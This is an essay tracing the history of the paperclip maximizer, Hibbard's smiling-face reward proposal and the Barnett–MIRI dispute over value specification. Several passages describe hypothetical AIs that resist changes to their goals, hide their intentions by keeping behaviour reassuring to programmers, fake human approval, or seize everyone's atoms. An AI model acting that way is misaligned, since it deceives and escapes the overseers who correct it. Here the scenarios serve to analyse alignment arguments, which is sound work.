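In December 2018 Yudkowsky explained on Twitter what he originally had in mind. In the scenario he described, people lose control of a superintelligence so completely that it ends up with a utility function that "from our perspective seems randomly-rolled". The things that best satisfy this function per gram happen to be "tiny molecular structures resembling a paperclip".

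The phrase "gram for gram" explains why the structures are tiny. An ordinary steel paperclip weighs about a gram and contains roughly 10²² atoms. Suppose a machine values every example of a certain bent shape equally, whatever its size. If it can make the shape from 1,000 atoms, a gram of material gives it about 10¹⁹ copies instead of one. A machine with a limited amount of matter would therefore make molecules rather than ordinary paperclips. The shape could be almost anything, which is why Yudkowsky and others started to call it a squiggle.

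According to a historical note in the renamed wiki entry, many people thought that somebody had told the AI to make paperclips, and that the lesson was about outer alignment, or giving an AI the right goal. The first version of the note stated as fact that "the originally intended lesson" was about inner alignment, where the humans gave the AI some other goal but its internal processes settled on one that looks arbitrary to us. In the next edit, Arnold attributed this claim to Yudkowsky, who "has since stated" it. The second version is more accurate because it presents the intended lesson as Yudkowsky's account of what he meant, rather than as established fact.

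By October 2022, Yudkowsky had become impatient with the popular reading. When somebody on Twitter defended it, he called it "exactly the misunderstanding I'm complaining about" and described the related lesson as "false and not valuable". One LessWrong member began to doubt their own sanity, because they had seen the popular version nearly everywhere, including in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Another wondered why anyone trying to save the world would let people misunderstand his best-known metaphor for ten years before correcting them. Yudkowsky had in fact explained it in 2018, but that was 15 years after his first known message about it.

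The disagreement affects how people would try to reduce the danger. If the danger comes from a machine that does exactly what people ask, they can reduce it by asking more carefully. If training can leave a machine with a goal that nobody chose, a better-worded request will not help much, and researchers need ways to find out what the machine has learned. People who take the popular version literally may also dismiss the subject, because no sensible company would tell a superintelligence to make as many paperclips as it can.

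One LessWrong member suggested a reading between the two, in which the paperclips, like Bill Hibbard's smiling faces, stand for any goal that differs from what people really care about. On this reading, an AI that pursues any stated goal hard enough will find ways to score well that its makers did not want, so they would have to state the goal extremely precisely.

Several members objected to the new name. One argued that the paperclip maximizer and the squiggle maximizer are different ideas with different implications, and that a shared origin "is just etymology". Another found the paperclip story useful for beginners and had seen no argument that an AI would be more likely to end up making squiggles than anything else. A third asked whether every AI that failed at inner alignment would become a squiggle maximizer, or only some. The entry doesn't answer this. An AI might well learn a messy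 collection of goals, some close to what its makers wanted, and then it wouldn't try to maximize any single molecule.

### What the example meant before 2018

Yudkowsky often used the example in the years before he explained the molecules, but in a different way. Caplan (2016), an economist who doubted his arguments, quoted a list of statements that Yudkowsky had challenged him to deny. One of them, called instrumental convergence, holds that very different goals lead machines to seek the same resources. Yudkowsky illustrated it by writing that "a paperclip maximizer doesn't hate you" but can make paperclips out of your atoms. This is Clemmensen's 1996 argument with a particular goal added. It works equally well whether somebody chose the goal, programmed it by accident or trained it into the machine without noticing.

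Yudkowsky's own encyclopedia entry, *Paperclip maximizer*, defines the machine more exactly, as one that always takes the action it expects to lead to the most paperclips. Its utility is proportional to the number of paperclips multiplied by the number of seconds each one lasts, so two paperclips that last ten years are worth as much as one that lasts 20 years. The entry does not mention molecules or squiggles, and it does not explain how the machine got its goal.

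The machine in Bostrom's paper has a slightly different goal, which is to *manufacture* as many paperclips as possible. With enough metal for 1,000 paperclips, it could melt them down and remake them repeatedly, while Yudkowsky's machine would protect the first 1,000. The old LessWrong entry had a third version, in which the machine's goal is to have paperclips "in its collection" and it might begin by buying some. Nobody seems to have argued over these differences, probably because all three machines would eventually have a reason to take the atoms in everyone's bodies.

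The versions differ more in how the machine gets its goal:

| Date | Version | What the machine wants | Where the goal comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2003 | Yudkowsky's message to the Extropians | An infinite number of paperclips | No explanation |
| Summer 2003 | Bostrom, first passage | To manufacture as many paperclips as possible | No explanation; the goal is "completely arbitrary" |
| Summer 2003 | Bostrom, second passage | The same | Well-meaning programmers make a mistake |
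| 2014 | Bostrom's *Superintelligence* | To manufacture as many paperclips as possible | People give it to an AI that runs a factory |
| 2016 | Yudkowsky, as quoted by Caplan | Paperclips | No explanation |
| December 2018 | Yudkowsky on Twitter | Tiny molecules shaped like paperclips | People completely lose control of the AI's utility function |
| By April 2023 | The note in the wiki entry | Molecular squiggles | The AI's internal processes settle on it, although people gave it another goal |

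Nobody asks for paperclips in either text from 2003. Bostrom's programmers were trying to build something good for humanity and built a paperclip maker by mistake. The request comes from his 2014 book, in which the AI manages production in a factory. *the misfit prodigy* describes a system "tasked with improving the output of a paperclip factory" and then continues with Bostrom's words from 2003, as if he had written them about the factory. In another version, a paperclip company happens to be the first to discover how to build a real AI.

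Yudkowsky is therefore right that the popular story contains something that was missing at the start. But Bostrom, rather than careless readers, added it in the book that introduced many of those readers to the subject.

The evidence for an inner-alignment meaning is much weaker. The term dates only from around 2019, and although Yudkowsky could have had the idea before it had a name, nothing in his 2003 message expresses it. He described what such a machine would be like but not where its goal came from. If anything, his use of AIXI-tl in the same thread is evidence against this meaning. AIXI-tl pursues the reward specified in its definition, not a hidden goal picked up in training, and the problem is that this reward isn't what people want.

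Even Yudkowsky's 2018 explanation does not clearly describe inner alignment. His phrase "utter alignment failure" could cover programmers who wrote the wrong utility function as well as a machine that learned the wrong one. Claude labeled this explanation "inner alignment" in the timeline from its research for the LessWrong reply, but the words it quoted from Yudkowsky do not include the term.

People on both sides of the dispute call Bostrom's second passage an example of outer alignment, which is also slightly misleading. He assumed that programmers would design the goal system directly. The machine would then have no training in which it could learn a different goal, so the distinction between outer and inner alignment failures hardly arises. Outer alignment is the closer fit because the error is in what the programmers wrote, but they did not ask for the wrong thing in the way the popular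 story suggests.

Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's 2003 writings are more alike than their later accounts are. Both men imagined a highly intelligent machine with a goal that no human would think worth having. Bostrom called the goal "completely arbitrary", which means nearly the same thing as "randomly-rolled", the term Yudkowsky used in 2018.

### One idea or two?

Michael Dickens, a LessWrong member, asked whether the popular paperclip maximizer was a misreading of Yudkowsky. He thought the evidence favoured Bostrom as the original source. Bostrom seemed to him to be introducing an idea, while Yudkowsky mentioned paperclips without context, perhaps because he was referring to Bostrom's paper. If Yudkowsky was instead referring to an earlier example of his own, Dickens asked where it was. He concluded that Yudkowsky had probably misremembered, but allowed that Bostrom might have misunderstood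 something Yudkowsky told him in private.

The dates make this harder to believe. To allude to the paper on 11 March, Yudkowsky would have had to see a draft or hear about it more than four months before the conference. That is possible, because Bostrom knew his work and might have asked for his comments. But other members of the list would not have recognized an allusion to an unpublished paper.

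The difference in style is also smaller than Dickens suggests. Bostrom's first mention is half a sentence, introduced by "such as". Both his and Yudkowsky's read like examples they thought of while writing. A writer can make up a pointless goal and mention it without introduction, so a casual mention is weak evidence that the idea was already in circulation.

In the same paper, Bostrom cited Yudkowsky for the AI-box experiment and for Friendly AI, but he credited nobody for the paperclips. Since he was willing to credit Yudkowsky for the other two ideas, he probably did not think he was borrowing this one. He may have forgotten where he heard it, or thought it too minor to need a reference.

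The reply to Dickens proposed that Bostrom and Yudkowsky had invented the example independently, on the grounds that Bostrom used it to illustrate a failure of outer alignment and Yudkowsky a failure of inner alignment. This argument assumes what it needs to prove, because the only evidence that Yudkowsky meant inner alignment comes from his explanations many years later. Read without those explanations, the two texts from 2003 make closely related points.

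Both men chose paperclips when they could have chosen thumbtacks, buttons or teaspoons, which is evidence against independent invention. The strength of this evidence depends on how obvious a choice paperclips are. Suppose that, before noticing the shared object, we thought it four times as likely that each man made up his own example as that one took it from the other or both took it from the same source. If one in 20 people who needed a trivial object would pick paperclips, the chance of independent invention falls from 80% to about 17%. If one in five would, it falls only to 44%. These figures are made up, but one in five may be more realistic, because paperclips come easily to mind for someone sitting at a desk.

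A common source seems somewhat more likely to me than coincidence, because the two men had so much contact and the texts were written so close together. The source could have been a conversation between them, as the wiki once stated, or a remark by a third person whom neither remembers. Bostrom's drafts or the two men's private emails from 2002 and early 2003 might show which. On the evidence available, Yudkowsky wrote the earliest surviving mention, and Bostrom wrote the earliest known explanation of what such a machine would do to the earth.

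Much of the idea was older than either text. *Creating Friendly AI*, which Bostrom cited in his paper, already discussed Minsky's Riemann hypothesis example. That scenario is nearly the same, with mathematics in place of paperclips. But a mathematician might want the hypothesis settled, and some readers would feel that the machine was at least doing something worthwhile, which they would not feel about a galaxy of paperclips.

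## Hibbard, Yudkowsky and the smiling-face example

The smiling-face example began as an objection to a real proposal, whereas nobody ever proposed building a machine that wanted only paperclips. In 2001 Bill Hibbard suggested that intelligent machines should learn to recognize human happiness and find it rewarding. Yudkowsky answered that such a machine might fill the galaxy with tiny smiling faces. He published the objection in a book chapter and a blog post, while most of Hibbard's answers are in emails.

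### Hibbard's proposal

In *Super-intelligent Machines*, a three-page article in the magazine *Computer Graphics*, Hibbard (2001) proposed giving machines an emotion, unconditional love for all humans, rather than laws to obey. He started from Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, the first of which forbids robots to harm people. Hibbard thought all such laws were ambiguous, and pictured a "super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes".

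In Hibbard's scheme, relatively simple machines would first learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Designers would then hard-wire the result into more intelligent machines, so that human happiness rewarded them and unhappiness punished them. These machines would also learn to predict future happiness and count the predictions as rewards. The scheme is a kind of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to repeat whatever earns it more reward.

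Hibbard saw that a reward could go wrong, and he warned against reducing a machine's values to a single number such as average happiness, because the machine might then cause the deaths of unhappy people. If nine people score 8 for happiness and a tenth scores 2, the average is 7.4, and it rises to 8 when the tenth person dies. He wanted the machine to value each person separately, as a mother values each of her children, and the law to require this of every intelligent machine.

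### Mannequins before smiley faces

Yudkowsky and Hibbard were arguing about the proposal on SL4 by December 2002. Yudkowsky argued that a simple reinforcement system would delete its own reward mechanism as soon as it could rewrite itself, because the mechanism changes the system's goals and the system would resist this for the same reason as Bostrom's paperclip maker. He also asked how the design would recover if happiness turned out not to be what people really wanted. His objections at this stage did not involve smiling faces.

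The tiny figures appeared the following May, in an argument about government regulation. Hibbard's *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003) accused the Singularity Institute of ignoring the need for it. Yudkowsky challenged him to name one specific regulation that a government could enforce. On 29 May Hibbard offered a draft. Any learning machine above a certain power, which he guessed might be 10¹⁵ operations a second, would have to start with human happiness as its only reward. Experts in human behaviour would train the part of the machine that recognized happiness.

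Yudkowsky replied about an hour and a half later. He wrote that "euphoride", evidently a pleasure drug, would satisfy the rule, and so would "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". The machine would appear to work until it could replace people with the mannequins. This is the earliest known version of the smiling-face example, and he sent it eleven weeks after his message about paperclips.

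Hibbard quoted these lines the next day and answered that an intelligent mind would build a detailed model of the world, which would connect happiness with family, friends, freedom and meaningful work. He said he loved to hear happiness in his wife's voice, but never thought of replacing her with "a doll and a tape recording". The comparison is weaker than it looks because Hibbard cared about his wife as well as the sound of her voice, whereas his regulation would give the machine only one thing to care about at the start.

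Hibbard also complained that the objection would apply to any values defined by things a machine can observe. Yudkowsky later said much the same, but thought this made the objection stronger.

### The exchange of June 2006

Three years later Yudkowsky posted a draft of his chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book Bostrom was editing, and asked for corrections. In the draft he quoted the 2001 proposal as an example of technical failure, in which a program does something its makers did not expect. He asked whether a superintelligence built this way would leave the galaxy "tiled with tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces".

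Hibbard answered on 5 June, writing to SL4, extropy-chat, the World Transhumanist Association's list and a list for AI researchers. He had three complaints:

- Yudkowsky had followed the quotation with a story about an army neural network that failed, although Hibbard had never proposed using a network of that kind.
- By the time anyone could build a superintelligence, machines would recognize human expressions better than people do, so smiley faces would not fool them.
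- He had replaced the hard-wired design in 2004. In the new version, people's agreement would keep teaching the machine what happiness was, and happiness so defined would reward its actions.

Hibbard's second complaint does not fit well with what he had written before. In 2001 he proposed that "relatively simple machines" learn to recognize happiness, and in May 2003 he told SL4 that "current or near-future" technology could do it. These statements gave Yudkowsky some grounds for imagining a crude recognizer.

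On 6 June Yudkowsky explained why he had singled out Hibbard. The book's editors wanted him to quote particular people, but most of those who had made similar mistakes had made them in conversation or on mailing lists. He thought it unreasonable to hold an email written in half an hour to the standards of a journal, and he believed Hibbard's text came from "a peer-reviewed AI journal". It was actually a column in a computer-graphics magazine. Hibbard opened it by admitting that it was off his usual subject, and he invited comments. But he did not correct Yudkowsky in 2006, and he himself called the column a paper.

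The next day Hibbard (2006) asked whether Yudkowsky was predicting that reinforcement learning would fail to produce intelligence or fail to produce friendliness. He thought the smiley-face story confused the two, because it required a machine intelligent enough to run the galaxy but unable to tell a drawing from a person.

Yudkowsky replied on 12 June that the machine could easily tell human smiles from smiley faces, but that what mattered was whether it would put them in the same category. He imagined training an AI on three human smiles, marked as good examples, and a dozen pictures of dogs, cats, boats and a car, marked as bad ones. A rule that accepts only human smiles fits all these examples, and so does a rule that also accepts smiley faces. The AI cannot tell from these examples alone which rule the trainer had in mind.

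Even in a very small case, many rules can fit the same labelled examples. A picture made of four squares, each black or white, can take 16 forms, and there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 ways to sort those forms into "smile" and "not a smile". If a trainer labels ten of them, 2⁶ = 64 ways of sorting still agree with every label but differ on the other six pictures. Any learning program will favour some of the 64 over others, but being more intelligent does not by itself make it favour the one the trainer wanted.

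Hibbard answered on 15 June that reinforcement learning is a way of stating a problem, which many algorithms might solve, including some not yet invented, so Yudkowsky could not refute it by pointing to one bad algorithm. Hibbard argued that human brains learn by reinforcement and agree about what counts as a human, and that a machine rewarded for agreeing with people would learn to classify things as they do. He had written of a machine that "recognizes" emotions as accurately as people, but he accepted the correction that it was better to speak of classifying them as people do.

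Yudkowsky had anticipated Hibbard's appeal to agreement. He suggested that the machine might make tiny speakers that chirped "Yes! Good job!" and count them as people agreeing with it. Hibbard answered this passage only by saying that he had never proposed neural networks as the way to build intelligence. His appeal to agreement does not answer this objection, because the machine would try to match human judgement only if it already had the right idea of what a human judgement was.

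Yudkowsky had the better argument about the 2001 design, because its designers would fix the definition of happiness before the machine became superintelligent. The machine might later understand that a smiley face was not a happy person and still find it rewarding. But he was too quick to dismiss the 2004 design as essentially the same. That machine would keep learning from people, who could correct its early mistakes, at least until it was powerful enough to fake or control their agreement.

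### The network that learned the weather

The army story behind Hibbard's first complaint is older than his dispute with Yudkowsky. As Yudkowsky told it in the chapter, researchers trained a neural network, a program that adjusts itself to fit examples, on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. It then sorted another 100 photographs perfectly, but when the Pentagon tested it, it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, and the network had learned to detect the weather.

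Yudkowsky added a note that the story "may be apocryphal" and that he had not found a first-hand report. According to a poster in the LessWrong thread *machine learning and unintended consequences*, one of the two versions he cited, Fraser (1998), carried a similar warning. In their emails, though, Hibbard and Yudkowsky both wrote as if the experiment had happened. Hibbard referred to "the US Army's primitive neural network experiments", and Yudkowsky said a network the size of a planet would have failed in the same way.

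The writer Gwern Branwen spent years looking for the original experiment. In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, Branwen concludes that it never happened as people tell it. Versions of the story disagree about whether the network learned the weather, the angle of the shadows, or a difference in how two rolls of film were developed. Branwen traces the story to the 1960s, when at a conference the computer scientist Edward Fredkin asked a speculative question about early research on detecting tanks. The researchers had chosen their photographs in a way that avoided the problem.

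About half a century later, Fredkin wrote in an email that he had stood up after a talk in Los Angeles and suggested that the network was only telling a bright picture from a dim one. In his account the tanks were in the sunny picture, the reverse of Yudkowsky's version. If Branwen is right, people retold a question from the audience as the result of the experiment.

Some writers who retold the tank story treated it as doubtful and others as fact, with no steady trend over time. The blog post *Detecting Tanks* quotes a 1992 version, the earliest that Branwen lists apart from the anecdotes of the 1960s. That version already calls the story a "legend". But a computing textbook by Linda Null and Julia Lobur, first published in 2003, told students that the US military had carried out a project "exactly like" it. Yudkowsky restored the doubt in his chapter and kept it in 2008. Marvin Minsky told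 the story as fact in 2011, and the following year Blay Whitby's beginner's guide to AI called it an urban myth. The AI Incident Database's entry, *Incident 29*, describes the story as "potentially apocryphal" but lists the US government as the system's alleged developer and as its victim.

A newer story has also started to be retold inaccurately. In 2016 Marco Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad program that told wolves from dogs by detecting snow, to see whether people would notice the fault. By June 2017 an article had presented the fault as an accident.

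Branwen accepts that networks can learn accidental features of their training pictures, but recommends using real examples. Yudkowsky's point about categories does not depend on whether the army ever made this mistake, since many rules fit the same labels either way. The tank story made the failure sound like something that had already happened to serious researchers, but it also made it easy for Hibbard to reject the comparison without dealing with the general problem.

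### What the published versions kept

In the chapter, published in 2008, Yudkowsky kept his promise to mention Hibbard's disagreement. In a note, he linked to both men's replies, reported Hibbard's view that the tank comparison did not apply to reinforcement learning in general, and described the 2004 design. The main text still quoted the 2001 column. Hibbard had asked him to use the newer paper, but Yudkowsky thought none of its paragraphs would introduce the idea as clearly to outsiders. Most readers therefore had to follow the note to learn that Hibbard had already abandoned the quoted proposal.

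The quotation also ends just before two relevant sentences. In the first, Hibbard proposed that machines should value not only people's happiness but also measures of their quality of life, such as health and wealth. In the second, he warned against reducing a machine's values to one number. Neither sentence answers the objection about categories, because a machine could misclassify health too. But a reader of the chapter would not learn that Hibbard had thought about how a reward might backfire.

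Yudkowsky returned to the dispute that August in a blog post, *Magical Categories*. In the chapter he had asked whether the galaxy would end up tiled with smiley faces, but in the post he recalled having mentioned that "Hibbard's AI ends up" doing so. The question was always rhetorical, since he had told Hibbard in 2006 that he was arguing the proposal would destroy the world. To show that he was not attacking a straw man, he repeated that the column came from a peer-reviewed journal and added that Hibbard "later wrote a whole book about it". The column was actually a summary of a book draft that was already online. The claim about peer review still appears in the edited book of Yudkowsky's posts.

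The post also makes a separate objection. Even if the machine learned exactly what Hibbard meant by a smile, it could wire a person's face into a permanent smile and make copies of it. The machine would have learned the right category, but that category would be a bad thing to maximize. People who remember only the smiley faces can easily confuse the two objections.

Yudkowsky linked to the emails at the end, but told readers, "You already got the important parts." Hibbard's own summary in *Reply to AIRisk* (2006) is also selective. He accused Yudkowsky of a "preference for drama over reason" and pointed out that even simple networks can learn to tell smiley faces from human ones, which Yudkowsky had never denied.

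| Point made in the emails | Yudkowsky's chapter | Yudkowsky's blog post | Hibbard's summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning is not one algorithm | In a note | Missing | Included |
| A superintelligence would not mistake a smiley face for a person | Answered in general terms, without Hibbard's name | Quoted and answered | Included |
| Telling two things apart is different from classifying them | Not spelled out | Explained at length | Missing |
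| Hibbard had changed his design | In a note | Mentioned and rejected | Missing |

The summary is useful mainly for its links to the exchange, which Hibbard put on his website, including both of Yudkowsky's long replies. Anyone can check either man's short version against what they wrote at the time. We know from the exchange that Yudkowsky conceded that the machine could tell the faces apart, and that Hibbard conceded that "classify" was the better word.

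Hibbard's archive also has gaps. In his copy of Yudkowsky's message of 29 May 2003, an ellipsis replaces the passage about mannequins. He had kept the message to illustrate what he saw as the Singularity Institute's contempt for democracy, so he saved the part about Congress. The mannequin passage appears in the reply he sent the next day, where he quoted it to disagree with it.

### The error Hibbard admitted

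In September 2012 Hibbard announced that his idea did contain a mistake, though a different one. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012), he wrote that the machine would modify people to make them easier to satisfy. He credited the general problem to Marcus Hutter's 2005 book and a paper by Daniel Dewey. He still rejected the smiley-face argument, and now considered it "moot".

Others had already made a very similar argument to Hibbard directly. In his 2003 message, Yudkowsky mentioned the drug before the mannequins. In June 2006 an SL4 member, Robin Lee Powell, objected that the machine could find people's pleasure centres and leave them switched on. Hibbard replied that most people would not recognize "long-term life satisfaction" in someone in that state, and that the machine would share this judgement. He may have forgotten both exchanges by 2012, or the argument may have convinced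 him only when Hutter and Dewey made it formally.

Yudkowsky did not use the drug example against Hibbard in the chapter or the blog post. The tiny faces therefore became the well-known objection, although Hibbard never accepted it. The drug example, which was the half of the 2003 message closest to the error he did admit, dropped out of later accounts. This fits the prediction that people will remember a vivid example longer than the reasoning around it.

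Despite the dispute, Hibbard became a research associate at Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute that December. The institute also gave a prize that month to the paper containing his replacement design, according to *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, Hibbard's dated list of his own writings.

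## The dispute over what was argued about specifying human values

Ten years after his emails to Hibbard, Yudkowsky was still using smiles as an example. In a 2016 talk he imagined programmers who build an AI to produce as many smiles as possible. The AI asks whether it may inject people with heroin, and the programmers add a penalty for giving people drugs. As it becomes more intelligent, it thinks of altering human brains to make their own opiates. It also realizes that the programmers would object, so it keeps its behaviour reassuring.

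By 2023 people disagreed about what this story was supposed to show. Language models, programs trained to predict text, could by then give sensible answers to everyday moral questions. Some critics thought this counted against what Yudkowsky and his colleagues at MIRI, the renamed Singularity Institute, had written since about 2007. The critics remembered MIRI arguing that a central and difficult part of making AI safe would be producing a function that ranks outcomes as humans would, but Yudkowsky and his colleagues remembered their argument differently.

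The dispute was not settled, even though the publications in question survive and their authors took part in it. Good records and living witnesses may therefore not be enough to settle a disagreement about an old argument.

### Barnett's case

The most careful version of the criticism came from Matthew Barnett, a LessWrong member who was more optimistic than Yudkowsky about controlling AI. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett 2023) separated the problem of producing an explicit function that judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person does from the problem of getting an AI to care about maximizing that function. Barnett argued that MIRI had presented both as hard, and that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, was well on the way to solving the first.

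He supported this with quotations, including these:

- An entry on Arbital, an online encyclopedia that Yudkowsky wrote for, described the problem of "pinpointing valuable outcomes to an advanced agent". It named the complexity of human values as a central difficulty.
- Soares wrote in a 2016 paper that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task".
- In a 2017 talk, Soares used the scene in *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse orders a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. He called this "pretty realistic" by the standards of fictional AI.
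- Another Arbital entry, which Barnett took to be Yudkowsky's, imagined a function that takes a physical description of the universe and returns "our true intended notion of value". For a superintelligence, its author thought, this "probably solves the whole problem". As of 2017, every formal proposal for a program that could learn such a function had failed.

Barnett later added a warning to the top of the post: "I'm not saying that MIRI thought AIs wouldn't understand human values." He explained that an AI could understand people's values and still lie about them or stay silent, which would make it useless as a function for specifying them. GPT-4, however, gave its judgements openly when asked. Barnett did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values. He concluded only that MIRI's staff should consider the whole problem somewhat easier than they used to.

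### The replies from MIRI

Yudkowsky answered that if anyone had asked him years earlier whether a superintelligence would be good at predicting what people write, he would have said yes. Soares did not "particularly recall" anybody arguing otherwise. He remembered people saying that of course an AI could read Wikipedia, observe some humans and work out what they value, but that "the hard bit is in making it care". In an earlier post, *what i mean by alignment is in large part about making*, he had written that the "lion's share" of the problem was pointing a powerful mind at anything at all, rather than choosing what to point it at.

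Both replies deal mainly with understanding, which Barnett had said was not his subject. Rob Bensinger, also on MIRI's staff, went through the quotations one at a time and addressed the disagreement more directly.

He noted that the AI in the smile story talks to its programmers in English and predicts what they will object to, so it hardly lacks understanding. Its goal works while the AI is weak and fails once the AI can consider more drastic plans. Bensinger also put Soares's sentence about extracting preferences back in context. The paper asks how a programmer could find the part of an AI's mind that represents a person's preferences and connect it to the AI's own goals, so that the connection survives as the AI learns more. For example, a machine that values diamonds might identify them by their carbon atoms. If it later adopts a theory of physics whose basic objects are protons, neutrons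 and electrons, it may no longer find any "carbon atoms" to value. Asking a language model moral questions does not solve that problem.

But Bensinger also conceded that in 2014 MIRI had "reluctantly settled on" the term "value specification" for the part of the problem that would remain once people could reliably make an AI maximize something simple, such as diamonds. He recalled that this had seemed "a smallish but nontrivial part of the problem". So MIRI did see a separate difficulty of roughly the kind Barnett described, although Bensinger remembered it as much smaller than Barnett believed.

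After Barnett specified what kind of function he meant, Bensinger doubted that MIRI had ever considered it important. He asked what anyone would gain from it, since developers could already ask a human. Barnett thought having the function in a computer was much more useful. A person might judge a few hundred outcomes a day, while developers training an AI may want millions of judgements.

### A passage that both sides quoted

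Barnett and Bensinger both relied on the same passage from MIRI's technical research agenda, which first appeared in 2014. In the passage, a superintelligence built to cure cancer steals resources and kidnaps test subjects. The agenda warns that it is not enough for a system to be able to work out what its makers intended. It compares such a system to people, who know that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction but use contraceptives anyway.

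Bensinger's quotation ends there, and the passage up to that point fully supports him. Barnett also quoted the next paragraph, which states that writing out the operators' full intentions in machine-readable form is "implausible if not impossible, even for simple tasks". This is clear evidence that MIRI thought specification was hard.

The rest of the paragraph doesn't help either man's case much. MIRI points out that nobody can write a rule that recognizes cats in pictures, but people can build systems that learn to recognize them from examples, and an AI might learn human values in the same way. MIRI was therefore saying that values were hard to write down by hand, and already expected machines to learn them. GPT-4 did learn its moral judgements from examples. This confirmed part of what the agenda proposed, and surprised only people who had expected the learning itself to be very difficult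 or to come much later.

The record is good enough to show what people said. MIRI's writers repeatedly described specifying values as hard, and they repeatedly warned that an AI could understand people's intentions without adopting them.

### The Outcome Pump

The most disputed text was the essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (Yudkowsky, 2007). Yudkowsky asked readers to imagine that their elderly mother is trapped in a burning building and that they use a wheelchair and cannot fetch her. They have an Outcome Pump, a device containing a tiny time machine that resets time unless a chosen outcome occurs. The user can also make some outcomes more likely by giving them a smaller chance of a reset.

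The pump "doesn't take English inputs", so the user shows it a photograph of the mother and sets it to favour futures in which she is further from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air.

This can happen without malice. Suppose an ordinary rescue, which leaves the mother 20 metres away, was originally 1,000 times as likely as an explosion that throws her 200 metres. The pump resets all but one in a million of the futures with a rescue, but only 1% of those with an explosion. The explosion is then 990 times as likely as the rescue (0.99 ÷ (1,000 × 0.000001)).

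If the user forbids explosions, the mother falls from a window and breaks her neck. The user wants her alive, uninjured and not traumatized. The user would accept the death of the family dog to save her, but not the death of a neighbour. Yudkowsky concluded that there is "no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality".

Barnett read this as a story about how hard it is to get all of a person's judgements into a wish. The essay describes those judgements as finite and contained in the person's brain, so he thought a function that matched an ordinary person's judgement would be good enough.

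In February 2024 Yudkowsky replied to cubefox, a LessWrong member who thought the essay had "not aged well". He wrote that it was about how much information has to get into a system's preferences, as opposed to its beliefs. He used 13,333 bits as an example, though any number from a hundred to a billion would have worked. He added that the essay did not rule out the possibility that getting those bits into the preferences was as easy as having people type in 13,333 yes-or-no answers.

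| Detail in the essay | Read as a problem of writing the wish | Read as a point about preferences |
|---|---|---|
| The pump does not take English | The user has to turn the wish into something measurable | The pump has no beliefs, so it cannot misunderstand anyone |
| Every correction leaves another disaster possible | Nobody can list all the exceptions | A short goal leaves out most of what people value |
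| A person's judgements are finite | A good enough copy of them would make a safe wish | They still have to end up in whatever steers events |
| A safe genie shares all the user's criteria | It needs a complete statement of the criteria | It has to act on the criteria, and knowing them is not enough |

Yudkowsky is right that the essay never predicts that a superintelligence would fail to understand people. Its example is an unintelligent machine, which would be a strange choice for making that prediction. But his 2024 summary makes the essay sound milder than it is. The original compares the growing list of exceptions to "a giant lookup table" and calls trying to write perfect wishes futile. It also warns that nobody can tell in advance which of their values will matter to a wish. A reader could reasonably conclude that Yudkowsky thought specifying human values was very difficult, not just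 that it would take a certain number of bits.

The essay can't show which of Barnett's two problems Yudkowsky considered harder, because the pump has only one of them. It pursues exactly the function its user enters, so anyone who could write the right function would have nothing left to solve. But a machine that learns from examples might be able to state the right function when asked and still pursue something else.

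One of the first readers to comment on the essay said that formalizing human morality seemed hopeless, and added, "Maybe we can ask an AI for help!" The suggestion was probably a joke, but it is close to what Barnett proposed 16 years later.

### Later notes and versions

In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note above the essay, saying that people were misrepresenting it as proof that he or MIRI had expected superintelligences to have trouble understanding or predicting human values. He also pointed out that its main example was "not about an Artificial Intelligence literally at all".

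That is literally true, but Yudkowsky was clearly thinking about AI when he wrote the essay. In it, he compares the user's corrections to a bad way of programming a computer to do arithmetic. When an early reader doubted that people would build a device they could not control, Yudkowsky replied with a version of I. J. Good's intelligence explosion that had pumps in place of machines. He said a powerful enough pump could wish for more powerful pumps, leading to "an explosion of optimization power".

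The note is signed and dated, so nobody should mistake it for part of the 2007 text. But it doesn't appear at the top of the copy on a site that collects Yudkowsky's posts, so people who read the essay there may get a different idea of its purpose.

An animated version of the essay appeared on 27 September 2023, eight days before Barnett's post. Its makers changed the wording slightly, with Yudkowsky's approval, and introduced it as the start of a series on "the outer alignment problem". The following year Barnett used the same term for the problem the essay describes. Yudkowsky called the distinction between outer and inner alignment "ahistorical and unYudkowskian", because someone else had invented it years after he wrote the essay. His approval of the script does not mean he approved of the introduction, but the animators, who were admirers, had understood the essay much as Barnett did.

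Barnett replied that he was using the term only as a convenient description. Yudkowsky's objection is fair, but it applies equally to the claim that his 2003 message about paperclips was originally about inner alignment.

### What the writers meant at the time

The two sides could agree on the wording of the old texts and still disagree about what "specifying" values meant. Barnett took it to mean producing a correct description of them, but it could also include getting that description into the AI's goals. Bensinger admitted that MIRI's use of the term had probably been "needlessly confusing". He also noticed that the three-sentence Arbital entry on value identification did not make clear whether the valuable outcomes were supposed to go into the agent's beliefs or its goals.

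Older evidence supports Yudkowsky's memory of what he argued about understanding. In June 2006, more than a year before the essay, he conceded to Hibbard that a superintelligence could tell the faces apart, so he did not invent this position after GPT-4 appeared.

The evidence is mixed on how much of the difficulty lay in specification. In his 2017 talk, Soares said that the critical work was "mostly in designing an effective value learning process" and in making sure that the machine pursued the resulting function. He did not say which task was larger, but in his later remark about the "lion's share" he attributed most of the difficulty to the second task. Soares may have moved towards that view after 2017, or he may always have held it and left it out of a talk for a general audience. An Arbital entry on the complexity of value is harder to reconcile with a small role for specification.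 It argues that building a machine that does the right thing is "quite hard" because "niceness requires a lot of work to specify".

People tend to remember their old opinions as closer to their present ones than they were, which is a reason for caution about what Soares and Bensinger recall. But this doesn't favor Barnett's interpretation, because he was remembering too. He wrote that he "distinctly" recalled MIRI making a big deal of the problem, and then looked for quotations that showed it.

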